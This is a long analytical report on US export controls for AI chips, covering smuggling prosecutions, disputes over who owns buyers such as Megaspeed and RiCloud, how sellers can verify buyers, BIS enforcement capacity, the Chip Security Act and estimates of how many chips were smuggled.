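This comparison makes the red flags look more useful than they are, because anyone who knows how a case ended can find a warning that fits. Hao Global's supplier had an order from an American company, and a salesperson who saw 50 such orders in a month might have had no reason to single it out.

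The flags about headquarters would have helped less than those about users and addresses, because Hao Global really was a Texas company and Aperia was based in Singapore. The alleged lies were about what would happen to the servers after the sale. Ownership matters more in the part of the New York case that involves Shao, whose companies allegedly stood in for other buyers, and in the Cadence case, where the customer was a listed party under another name.

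### How prosecutors prove what someone knew

Prosecutors rarely have to argue that a defendant should have noticed something. They usually have messages in which people discuss it.

In the Texas case, Yuan allegedly agreed that the people he sent to inspect a batch of chips should not mention that it was going to China. He also allegedly discussed a false story to tell BIS about the customer. According to Fox, Yuan joined the conspiracy around 21 May 2025, after BIS had detained the chips. Prosecutors can base a conspiracy charge on an agreement to export chips, even if those chips never leave the country.

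Some messages in the New York case are stronger evidence than others. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive sent Liaw a news article about chip smuggling and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." When a broker later sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement about smuggling arrests, Liaw replied with sobbing emojis. A defence lawyer could say that such news might upset anyone who sells AI servers. The alleged text message identifying Megaspeed as the real buyer would be harder to explain, because it contradicts the name on the order.

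False papers are also evidence that a defendant knew the export was illegal. It is hard to think of an honest reason to show a government inspector fake servers, though a trader may have a commercial reason to hide a customer's name from a competitor. When a participant such as Sun pleads guilty, prosecutors may gain a witness who can explain what those involved understood at the time, although a jury may discount testimony from someone who hopes for a lighter sentence.

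The Cadence documents use two standards of knowledge. The US Department of Justice obtained a guilty plea to a criminal conspiracy and says Cadence and its employees knew who the customer was. BIS needed less for its civil settlement, in which Cadence admitted "knowledge or reason to know". The phrase "reason to know" can cover a finance employee who couldn't verify the customer and never learned about the university, but BIS did not have to rely on that employee alone, because others at the company knew who the customer was.

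### No penalty for an unanswered question alone

The government did not penalise any seller in these cases solely for leaving a question about a buyer's headquarters or ownership unanswered. The Cadence case comes closest, because the company's finance staff had failed to verify the customer, but BIS also had much stronger evidence.

Such penalties are likely to be rare, partly because failing to resolve a red flag is not usually a violation in itself. BIS must first show that a sale was unlawful, and by the time it has shown that the chips reached a forbidden buyer, it generally has better evidence than an incomplete form. BIS can also close a matter with a warning letter, which would attract far less attention than a settlement.

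If a seller ships .a chips without asking about the buyer's parent company, and the parent turns out to be in Shenzhen, BIS can still seek a penalty without proving that the seller knew. It can also treat the missing answer as a reason to increase the penalty.

### What the cases leave out

Only detected schemes reach a court, and they probably differ from the rest. Prosecutors prefer cases with clear evidence, so the defendants tend to be people who discussed their plans in writing or worked in front of cameras. A smuggler who says little and uses a real data centre as cover may never be indicted. A defendant's knowledge therefore seems easy to prove partly because of which cases prosecutors choose to bring.

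The routes may be misleading for the same reason. Hsu's chips passed through Singapore and Malaysia, and Company-1 was in Southeast Asia. In a November 2025 case described by CyberScoop, four people allegedly sent chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three more people with seeking chips from a California company for shipment through Thailand, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). These cases are decent evidence that smugglers use the region, and they fit BIS's decision in November to require licences for all three countries. But investigators who keep finding smugglers in Malaysia will keep looking there, and may pay less attention to a similar buyer in Madrid.

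Court cases also can't show how often a red flag is a false alarm. Suppose that 1,000 customers have bought their first AI chips since October 2022, that ten of them are smugglers, and that prosecutors catch four. All four court files will show a customer with flag 1, so the flag will look reliable even though 990 of the 1,000 customers who have it are honest. Measuring false alarms would require records of ordinary sales, which sellers have little reason to publish.

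The exports that red flags prevent are just as hard to count. If a seller asks for an installation address, gets no answer and cancels the order, nothing is exported and there is usually nothing to prosecute. Super Micro's refusal to deal with Megaspeed would probably have stayed private if prosecutors had not alleged that one of Super Micro's founders got around it.

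## Megaspeed and other buyers whose ownership is disputed

A seller can be unsure who controls a buyer even when the buyer gives its real name and a working address. The best-known example is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Super Micro stopped dealing with in February 2025. In November 2026, CBS News reported on a different problem, involving Nvidia partners in California whose Chinese parent companies were fairly easy to find.

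### From a games company to a large Nvidia customer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, that is roughly 6,700 servers, or more than 53,000 chips.

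The split came in the same year as the headquarters requirement, which may be a coincidence, since demand for AI computing also took off in 2023. The timing makes the identity of the new owners important. If a company in Shenzhen remained Megaspeed's ultimate parent, sellers that knew this needed licences from 17 November 2023. Sellers didn't need licences on that ground if Megaspeed really became independent and its managers ran it from Singapore.

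At least some of the servers went to Malaysia. A later New York Times analysis of trade records found that Aivres, a server maker in California, exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The servers went to Megaspeed and another cloud company, Aolani, which both serve the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). These figures don't show how much each company received.

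### The investigation and the replies

US officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, they carried out an in-person check in Singapore with local law enforcement, according to a statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments reported in CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, according to the US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation.

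In October 2025 Nvidia told reporters that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. Nvidia had apparently stopped supplying Megaspeed four months earlier, but a seller can drop a customer as a precaution without thinking it guilty. Ending direct sales also doesn't necessarily end the supply, since companies such as Super Micro sell servers containing Nvidia's chips.

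Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, was spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and went on to buy about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said that Megaspeed was owned and operated outside China, had no Chinese shareholders, and had not diverted chips as far as Nvidia could find.

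Megaspeed answered on 12 November that it had cooperated with US inspections and took export controls seriously. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently check its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the company also said it welcomed appropriate scrutiny.

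The Commerce Department was not satisfied and put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist later that month. The next day Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said his country would continue its own investigation, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). A listing is an administrative decision, and no court has found that Megaspeed broke the law.

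### Why counting the chips doesn't settle who controls Megaspeed

The census is a sensible way to test the allegation that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. If its records show 53,000 chips and the lawyers find all of them running in Malaysia, the allegation would look much weaker, whereas Megaspeed would have a lot to explain if 10,000 were missing. Either way, the lawyers could finish the census without learning who appoints Megaspeed's directors or whose money paid for the servers.

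Megaspeed's registration in Singapore doesn't determine whether it passes the headquarters test, and neither does its origin in a Chinese group, since owners can sell a business. Having Alibaba and ByteDance as customers doesn't affect the result either, but it has mattered under section 744.24, the control on data centres, since November 2026.

A complete record of Megaspeed's shareholders since the split, with evidence of where the ultimate parent company's managers work, would settle the question. If an individual owns Megaspeed directly, the answer depends on where Megaspeed's own managers worked. The terms of the split matter too. If 7Road's owners sold the shares to a friendly buyer but kept a right to buy them back, Megaspeed might not be independent even though the shareholder register would suggest it was.

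The dispute over Megaspeed's ownership now matters mainly for past sales. New orders need a licence whoever its parent is, because Megaspeed is on the blacklist, and all chips going to Singapore or Malaysia have needed one since 19 November. If the ultimate parent was in China all along, BIS could argue that sellers shipped a very large quantity of chips without the required licences. For .a chips shipped since early 2025, BIS might not have to show that the sellers knew where the parent was.

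Bloomberg reported that Aperia Cloud Services, the other Singapore company with prominent Nvidia links, bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and that Chinese government filings later linked the servers to a Shanghai AI company, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). Bloomberg didn't say how the Shanghai company got them. Whether the transfer was lawful may depend on its date, because Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market and could lawfully sell it there until autumn 2023.

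### Two Nvidia partners in California

On 25 November 2026, CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that uses public records to investigate smuggling, examined the ownership records at CBS's request.

RiCloud AI is a data centre company in San Jose. Its parent is Yuxing InfoTech, a company that has its headquarters in Shenzhen and whose shares trade in Hong Kong. Cong Yu, who runs Yuxing as chief executive and owns part of it, has a degree in national defence mobilisation from a college run by the Chinese military. RiCloud had become an Nvidia partner by December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later became a "preferred" partner with priority access to advanced chips. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Nvidia did not answer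 CBS's questions about what background checks it had done, and the US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

One of RiCloud's customers is Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer that earned $609,000 in 2025. In 2026 it agreed to pay RiCloud $120 million to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and its commitments to data centre deals reached between $488 million and $598 million, at least 800 times its income for the previous year. It made these commitments after appointing Li Qiang as its chairman. Li also chairs Yuxing, RiCloud's parent company. Agencia did not reply to CBS. In February it had described the new business as part of a review of opportunities "outside its core whisky business".

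A whisky importer that orders 2,400 AI chips closely resembles BIS's example of a bakery that orders lasers, and a seller would want to know who will use the chips and who will pay for them. The order may still have an ordinary explanation, since small listed companies often move into whatever business excites investors, and a new chairman naturally brings deals from companies he knows.

The second company is Aivres, the server maker that supplied Megaspeed. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, and changed its name after the US government blacklisted Inspur companies in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist, so a seller who searched for its name there would find nothing, but could find the connection in minutes by checking the company's previous name. Nvidia still gives Aivres "elite" status, the top tier for partners.

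C4ADS also looked at Topmost, which has reported links to a California businessman whom prosecutors have charged with smuggling chips to China. Deutscher (2026), in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*, adds that Topmost describes itself on its website as an authorised reseller for the server maker 2CRSi. In October 2026, 2CRSi disclosed that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client that, it said, "we ourselves had reported to the authorities". The headquarters test wouldn't help much with Topmost, because the concern is its reported links to the businessman and nothing in this account points to a Chinese parent.

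### Why a Chinese-owned company can buy in San Jose

RiCloud's parent is known and is in Shenzhen. If RiCloud were in Madrid, any seller would need a licence to send it advanced chips. But RiCloud is in San Jose, and Nvidia can ordinarily sell to it without a licence because a delivery inside California isn't an export. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that Nvidia classifies the sales as domestic in its public filings.

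RiCloud could then run the chips in California and let Yuxing use them from Shenzhen over the internet. The November 2026 rule appears not to cover data centres in the United States, so this would probably be lawful too, even though the rules are meant to keep this computing power from Chinese companies. The exception would be work for a military or other forbidden purpose.

RiCloud would, however, need a licence to send the servers abroad to its own data centre in Taiwan, because its parent is in Shenzhen. Its office in San Jose might let it claim the exclusion for American companies in Malaysia and the other four countries, but the exclusion wouldn't remove the older headquarters requirement. If RiCloud leases the servers to Agencia, RiCloud owns them and Agencia uses them, so a cautious exporter would check the headquarters of both.

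Aivres is different again because it sells servers to other companies. The headquarters test applies to whoever receives the chips, so an American exporter's Chinese parent doesn't create a licence requirement when the exporter ships to an independent buyer. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that the Journal traced 2,300 Blackwell chips from Aivres to an Indonesian telecoms provider with a Chinese customer, and that lawyers told the newspaper the arrangement complied with the rules at the time. The same sale would now need a licence because the chips are going to Indonesia. It would probably also need one under section 744.24, since 2,300 such chips have a TPP of around 80 million, above the 12 million threshold.

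Nor would the Affiliates Rule catch Aivres, as an American company, if the rule came back in January.

### A distributor with its headquarters in Hong Kong

On 4 December CBS followed up with *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026). *Nvidia's Key Southeast Asia Partner Is Part-Owned by China, CBS Investigation Finds* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the partner as VSTECS, a technology wholesaler. VSTECS owns four distributors that Nvidia lists as partners, in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines. Its shareholders include Eternal Asia, a logistics company that the Chinese state controls. Neither VSTECS nor Nvidia replied to CBS. CBS stressed that nobody has accused VSTECS of breaking the law and that its stock exchange filings disclose the ownership.

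The headquarters test does not depend on the state's shareholding, which attracted the headlines. VSTECS has its headquarters in Hong Kong, which counts as China for export controls. Its four distributors therefore have a parent in China, whether or not Eternal Asia is considered the ultimate parent, and a seller would need a licence to supply them with advanced computing items.

That doesn't mean anyone has broken the rule. Nvidia also makes PC graphics cards and less powerful server chips, many of which it can sell without a licence, even in China. The distributors may handle only those, or their suppliers may have licences.

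### The headquarters test for each buyer

| Buyer | Result on the facts above | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Unclear | Its full chain of owners since 2023, and where its senior managers work |
| RiCloud AI | Caught for deliveries abroad, but not for those in the United States | Where it installs the servers |
| Agencia Comercial Spirits | Not caught if its managers run it from Taiwan | Whether Li and his colleagues run it from Shenzhen, and whether it has a controlling shareholder there |
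| Aivres | Caught if it receives chips abroad, but not merely because it exports them to others | Where it takes delivery, and who receives the finished servers |
| VSTECS's four distributors | Caught | Whether they handle controlled chips, and under what licences |

If a private holding company in another country owned most of Yuxing, that company would be RiCloud's ultimate parent. Read literally, the test would then cover RiCloud's headquarters and the holding company's, but not Yuxing's, even though Yuxing sits between them. A seller would be unwise to rely on this gap, because a holding company with no staff of its own would probably have the same Shenzhen managers.

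### Whether ownership papers should be enough

Megaspeed is the only company here whose classification as Chinese-owned depends on the argument about hidden control. The parents of RiCloud and VSTECS appear in stock exchange filings, and Aivres's old name revealed its parent. All three would count as Chinese-owned even if formal ownership were the only test.

The best argument for relying on ownership papers is that a seller can obtain them and a judge can review them later. Control is a matter of degree, and a seller rarely sees loan agreements or knows who influences a chief executive. Dorsey's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025) notes that neither BIS's Affiliates Rule nor the Treasury's version uses a control standard. Without a clear rule, sellers may refuse to supply whole regions. Nvidia has reportedly told server makers to stop shipping to four Southeast Asian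 countries, which hurts honest buyers there as well as dishonest ones.

The opposing argument is that ownership on paper is easy to rearrange. A Chinese group can sell its overseas subsidiary to a friend, lend the subsidiary the money for the chips and then rent all of them back, giving up only its registered ownership. Dorsey adds that both agencies treat control as a red flag that could lead them to infer that an exporter knew of a violation. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, argues that checking names against lists and confirming an American address are not enough in such a risky trade.

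Funding is better evidence of control than staff or customers, particularly if a Chinese customer paid for the servers before they arrived or if a lender can replace the directors. An ordinary bank loan from Hong Kong is much weaker evidence.

Staff are useful evidence if the same people hold posts at both companies, as Li does at Yuxing and Agencia. Nationality is poor evidence of Chinese control. A seller that treated every Chinese-born manager as a sign of it would wrong many people and probably learn nothing. The military degree of Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, is a good reason to ask about end use, but it has no bearing on whether the company's headquarters is in Shenzhen, which it is.

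A buyer's customers are the hardest warning sign to weigh. A cloud company that earns 90 per cent of its revenue from ByteDance will do most of what ByteDance asks, but its owners may still be willing to cut ByteDance off if the US government told them to. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A company with $1 billion of revenue could still take $490 million from Chinese customers, enough for them to rent far more computing power than section 744.24 allows without a licence.

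Sellers still have reason to check a buyer's lenders and shared directors, even though the US government approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Kenyon. BIS can attach conditions to the sales it licenses and keeps the most powerful chips out of the policy of approving such sales, but it can do neither if a buyer has hidden its parent.

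The more persuasive position is that formal ownership and the place of management should decide whether the headquarters requirement applies, while signs of control should oblige the seller to ask further questions. A licence requirement that depended on "influence" would be almost impossible to obey. But a seller that knows a Chinese customer paid for the chips can't reasonably rely only on a Singapore certificate of incorporation, because the payment is a reason to suspect that the certificate may not show who controls the buyer. BIS can list the remaining doubtful companies by name, though with Megaspeed this took about two years from the start of the investigation.

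## How a seller can check what a buyer says

If a Singapore certificate of incorporation isn't enough, the seller needs better evidence. BIS suggests what information to collect from chip buyers but gives much less advice on how to test it. Its most detailed questions are about a related problem, where a factory doesn't know who is behind the chips it makes.

### BIS's questionnaire for chip designers

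Many chip designers own no factory and pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make their chips. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring foundries to report on certain designers and complete a questionnaire about each. The questionnaire, titled *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*, has 21 yes-or-no questions. For every "yes", the foundry must explain in writing how it resolved the problem.

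A foundry can answer some of BIS's questions in minutes, such as whether the designer's phone number has the wrong country code, or whether public filings show few employees at a company that claims to be large. BIS also asks about payments from companies that are in other countries and have no part in the deal.

In Question 3.A, which deals with hidden owners, BIS asks whether any company in the designer's corporate hierarchy, including its parent, subsidiaries and "ultimate beneficial owner", has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. This is broader than the headquarters requirement because it includes subsidiaries. But the question covers only companies, and a beneficial owner is usually a person. If someone in Shenzhen owns a designer headquartered in Kuala Lumpur, the foundry could truthfully answer "no".

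The form has no box for "unknown", so a foundry that traces a designer to an offshore company and can't trace ownership any further still has to choose yes or no. BIS asks whether the designer has refused to answer questions about end users and end uses, but not whether it has refused to name its owners. A careful foundry would answer "yes" and explain what it couldn't find out.

The best-known case behind the questionnaire involves Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Beijing-based designer. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* links the new rule to the diversion of TSMC's chips to Huawei. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million of these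 chips through front companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributed the diversion to weak vetting of TSMC's end customers.

The ownership question might not have helped, because Sophgo's Chinese headquarters was already known and Huawei was allegedly the real customer for the chips, not Sophgo's owner. Two of BIS's other questions look more useful: whether the quantity fits the designer's size and whether the stated use fits its business.

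In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that contracts could stop a foundry from analysing a customer's design files, and that it is hard to judge a chip's performance from those files. It therefore based the new controls partly on facts that a foundry can check itself or with the company that packages the chip, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. A server maker has no similar measurement it can use to check who owns a buyer.

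### What each method can establish

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways of checking compliance that the government or industry could put in place within about a year. A "high" rating means even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would find the method difficult to evade. A sophisticated buyer can get around a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced buyer can defeat a "low" method used on its own. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on tests.

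| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's certificate | What the buyer claimed and who signed | Whether the claim is true | Not rated |
| Tracing shipping papers | That the papers agree with one another | Forgery, and later resale | Low |
| Ownership and background checks | Recorded owners at the time of the search | Nominees, private agreements and later changes | Medium |
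| On-site inspection | Which machines are at a site that day | Who owns the buyer, and where the machines go next | High |
| Video inspection | The same, with less certainty | The same, and faked pictures | Medium |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips | That those chips were probably still in the country | The other chips, and the owner | High |
| Location signals | Roughly where a working chip is | Chips in transit or switched off, and the owner | High |

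The three methods the paper rates high all concern where chips are. Its two methods for identifying the buyer rate no higher than medium, so a seller has weaker tools for uncovering a hidden owner than for finding a missing server.

### Certificates and company records

A customer can sign a certificate with almost no effort, so it is most useful when it contains facts that someone else can confirm. A promise to "comply with US law" gives the seller nothing to check. If the certificate names a data centre and gives a contract number, the seller can phone the data centre and ask about the contract.

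The maker can also compare the stated use with the customer's accounts and business filings. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low because a buyer can set up or acquire a front company in a business that plausibly needs many chips. They suggest using an auditor with local expertise because customers can falsify the records they supply.

The paper finds that exporters now check ownership mostly by collecting documents, and some also consult a local company register. For high-risk sales, it proposes that the seller collect the details of every parent and beneficial owner, including their ownership percentages, and the names of directors and senior executives. The seller would screen them all against the government's lists, probably with commercial software that searches corporate filings, and then submit a signed form to BIS.

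The software's accuracy depends on its data. It also mainly checks buyers before a sale, so the seller won't learn from it that the Madrid company changed owners the following spring.

A new front company is also hard to check, because its register entry can be accurate and still reveal nothing. Tom's Hardware reports that the blacklisted Chinese server maker Sugon formed another company, Nettrix, to acquire Nvidia chips. Some registers also don't let the public freely look up shareholders. The seller then has to ask the customer for the shareholder records and trust them unless an independent agent or auditor confirms them.

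Avellar and Grunewald's second proposal is that auditors check whether exporters have done this work. BIS would approve the auditors and could compare their reports with export filings to catch sellers that left out a questionable customer. No such approval scheme exists yet. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) makes a related recommendation for stronger and more consistently enforced checks on intermediaries.

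### Visits and auditors

Before visiting the Madrid site, an inspector needs a list of the 200 servers' serial numbers. The inspector can then pick some servers at random, compare their labels with the list and check whether they work. Travel and staff time make this expensive for small orders, but a $60,000 audit would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $60 million order.

The Super Micro case shows how a visit can fail. The defendants allegedly built replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. They recommend checking visitors' and hosts' credentials, looking for signs of tampering and confirming that the equipment runs. A stronger test is to power on a chip and verify its identity using the cryptographic key inside it, which a replica can't pass.

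Inspectors also need a record of how many chips a buyer has acquired, so they can compare it with their own count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued servers at its sites equivalent to about 86,000. An inspector who knew only the second number would have missed the gap. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove that the chips went to China, since they could be in storage or at another site, but Megaspeed should be able to account for them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that sellers notify BIS of exports, reexports and changes in ownership of controlled chips, which would give inspectors a better record to work from.

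An auditor can inspect a data centre by live video, which is cheaper than travelling there. The auditor tells someone on site where to point the camera and asks them to hold up a code or open a particular rack, which makes it harder to pass off a recording or an AI-generated feed as live. Avellar and Grunewald still consider a video inspection easier to fake than a physical visit.

They also suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A smuggler with chips in Shenzhen would struggle to get one back to Kuala Lumpur in time. The disruption should be small, because in one study of 1,056 chips, the data centre already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. But BIS would need a register of chips and their owners, and the embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognise a fake.

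### BIS's own inspections

BIS carries out inspections called "end-use checks", some before it grants a licence and many more after shipment. Officers rate a check favourable if the buyer is complying, unfavourable if they find signs of a violation, and unverified if they can't finish, for example because they can't find the buyer or get into the building.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, of which only 54 took place before a licensing decision. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-licence check. So a seller can't assume that BIS will inspect the buyer when the seller applies for a licence.

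BIS's export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, did about 88 per cent of the checks. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 of them in June 2025, while a bill in the US House of Representatives gave the number as 11. Either way, each officer averaged about three checks a week across all controlled goods, often while covering several countries. Other staff did the rest. In a report on firearms exports, GAO warned that BIS had no guidance for staff of the government's trade agency who did some of its checks, and so could not be confident that they were qualified or impartial.

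The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found serious problems with checks in China and Hong Kong. From 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports for a check after shipment, or one in 14,600. Most exports are not AI chips and many carry little risk, so the ratio overstates the neglect. BIS's handling of the 642 is harder to excuse. It had left 99 of them open and had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on an internal watch list. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations, but its record is worrying now that the bureau is willing to consider H200 sales to China.

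BIS doesn't report in its annual summary how many checks went badly. For comparison, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that just under a third of the arms-export cases the State Department closed in the 2025 financial year were unfavourable. That programme covers different goods, so its failure rate can't simply be applied to AI servers.

Mondaq reports that BIS asked for $450 million for the 2027 financial year, up from $235 million. The new positions would include 40 export control officers abroad. Even 50 officers could visit only a small share of buyers, so sellers would still have to do most of the checking.

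### Location signals from the chip

A chip can also help show where it is. A server at a known location sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with its own cryptographic key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Madrid within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out Shenzhen.

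A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because congestion or a roundabout route can delay the reply from a chip that is where it should be. The system also needs many servers close to the places that smugglers use, because a 1,000-kilometre circle around Hanoi includes much of southern China.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, location verification software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The upper figure matches the estimate in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* of up to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. This is cheap for an industry in which a single order can be worth more. Nvidia is developing an optional version for its customers.

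Researchers disagree about how much to expect from this method. Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly but acknowledge that a smuggler could manipulate the delays or take over one of the servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours these signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads, but warns that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. CSET's caution seems right for the chips that matter most, since a smuggler can leave a chip unplugged or offline, and investigators then have only a missing reply to follow up.

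Even a perfect location signal would not show who owns the buyer. If the Madrid company secretly belongs to a group in Shenzhen, the signal will still correctly place all its chips in Spain.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location checking. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips that can reliably show whether anyone has diverted them. The department could choose signals from the chip, but "periodic" audits at the buyer's site would also qualify. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that buyers could prepare for periodic visits, which is a fair concern given the Super Micro allegations.

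The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that location features could give hackers a new way into the chips.

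The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that it includes the Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote that week. A former official told them that the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

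### What a bank has to find out

American banks have faced a similar problem for longer. When a company opens an account, a rule of the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) generally requires the bank to identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 per cent or more of the company. The bank must also identify one person with significant responsibility for running the company.

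The bank therefore knows when it can stop looking for owners. If five people each own 20 per cent of a company, the bank has no owners to identify and needs only the name of a manager. The headquarters requirement for AI chips has no ownership threshold for the seller to use, because BIS hasn't defined "ultimate parent". The suspended Affiliates Rule has a 50 per cent threshold, but only for listed owners.

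A bank has to trace ownership to people, so it would record the woman in Shenzhen who owns the Kuala Lumpur company, whereas a chip seller mainly looks for a parent company and its headquarters.

A bank has to verify that the people a customer names as its owners exist and are who they claim to be, but it can generally accept the customer's word that they are the owners unless it knows something that casts doubt on this. A chip seller that sees a red flag about ownership can't rely on the buyer's word. The bank has a stricter duty to ask, because skipping the identification breaks FinCEN's rule even if the customer is honest. A chip seller that skips its questions usually breaks no rule unless the sale itself was unlawful, but it runs a greater risk than the bank if the buyer's answer is wrong.

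WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes changes that FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026. Banks would no longer have to collect the same ownership information each time an existing customer opens another account, which FinCEN has already allowed by order. The other changes concern immigration status, work authorisation and the identification numbers that banks may accept. None of the changes alters the 25 per cent ownership threshold. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

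The relief makes sense for a bank, which keeps monitoring the customer's transactions. A chip maker may hear nothing from a buyer between orders, and a customer that was independent in March could have a Shenzhen parent by September. The chip maker should therefore check the buyer's ownership again with each order.

A seller could ask the buyer for the list of owners it gave its bank. A buyer that has already named its owners to a bank would find it harder to claim that it doesn't know who they are. The list would still omit anyone with a 24 per cent stake and could be years old.

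### How many chips get through

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for possibly false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers, to get 700,000. The published estimate combines the two.

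Nobody knows what share of smuggled chips investigators detect, and estimates of the total depend heavily on it. Epoch AI assumes a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have found 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. In the list of cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 chips, and no court has found that Megaspeed diverted any.

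Other estimates are similar. Researchers at CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its black-market model on the same work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

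These estimates cover only chips that physically entered China. They exclude, for example, servers that a seller unlawfully supplies to a Shenzhen group's subsidiary in Madrid and that stay there, although the headquarters red flag is meant to stop such sales.

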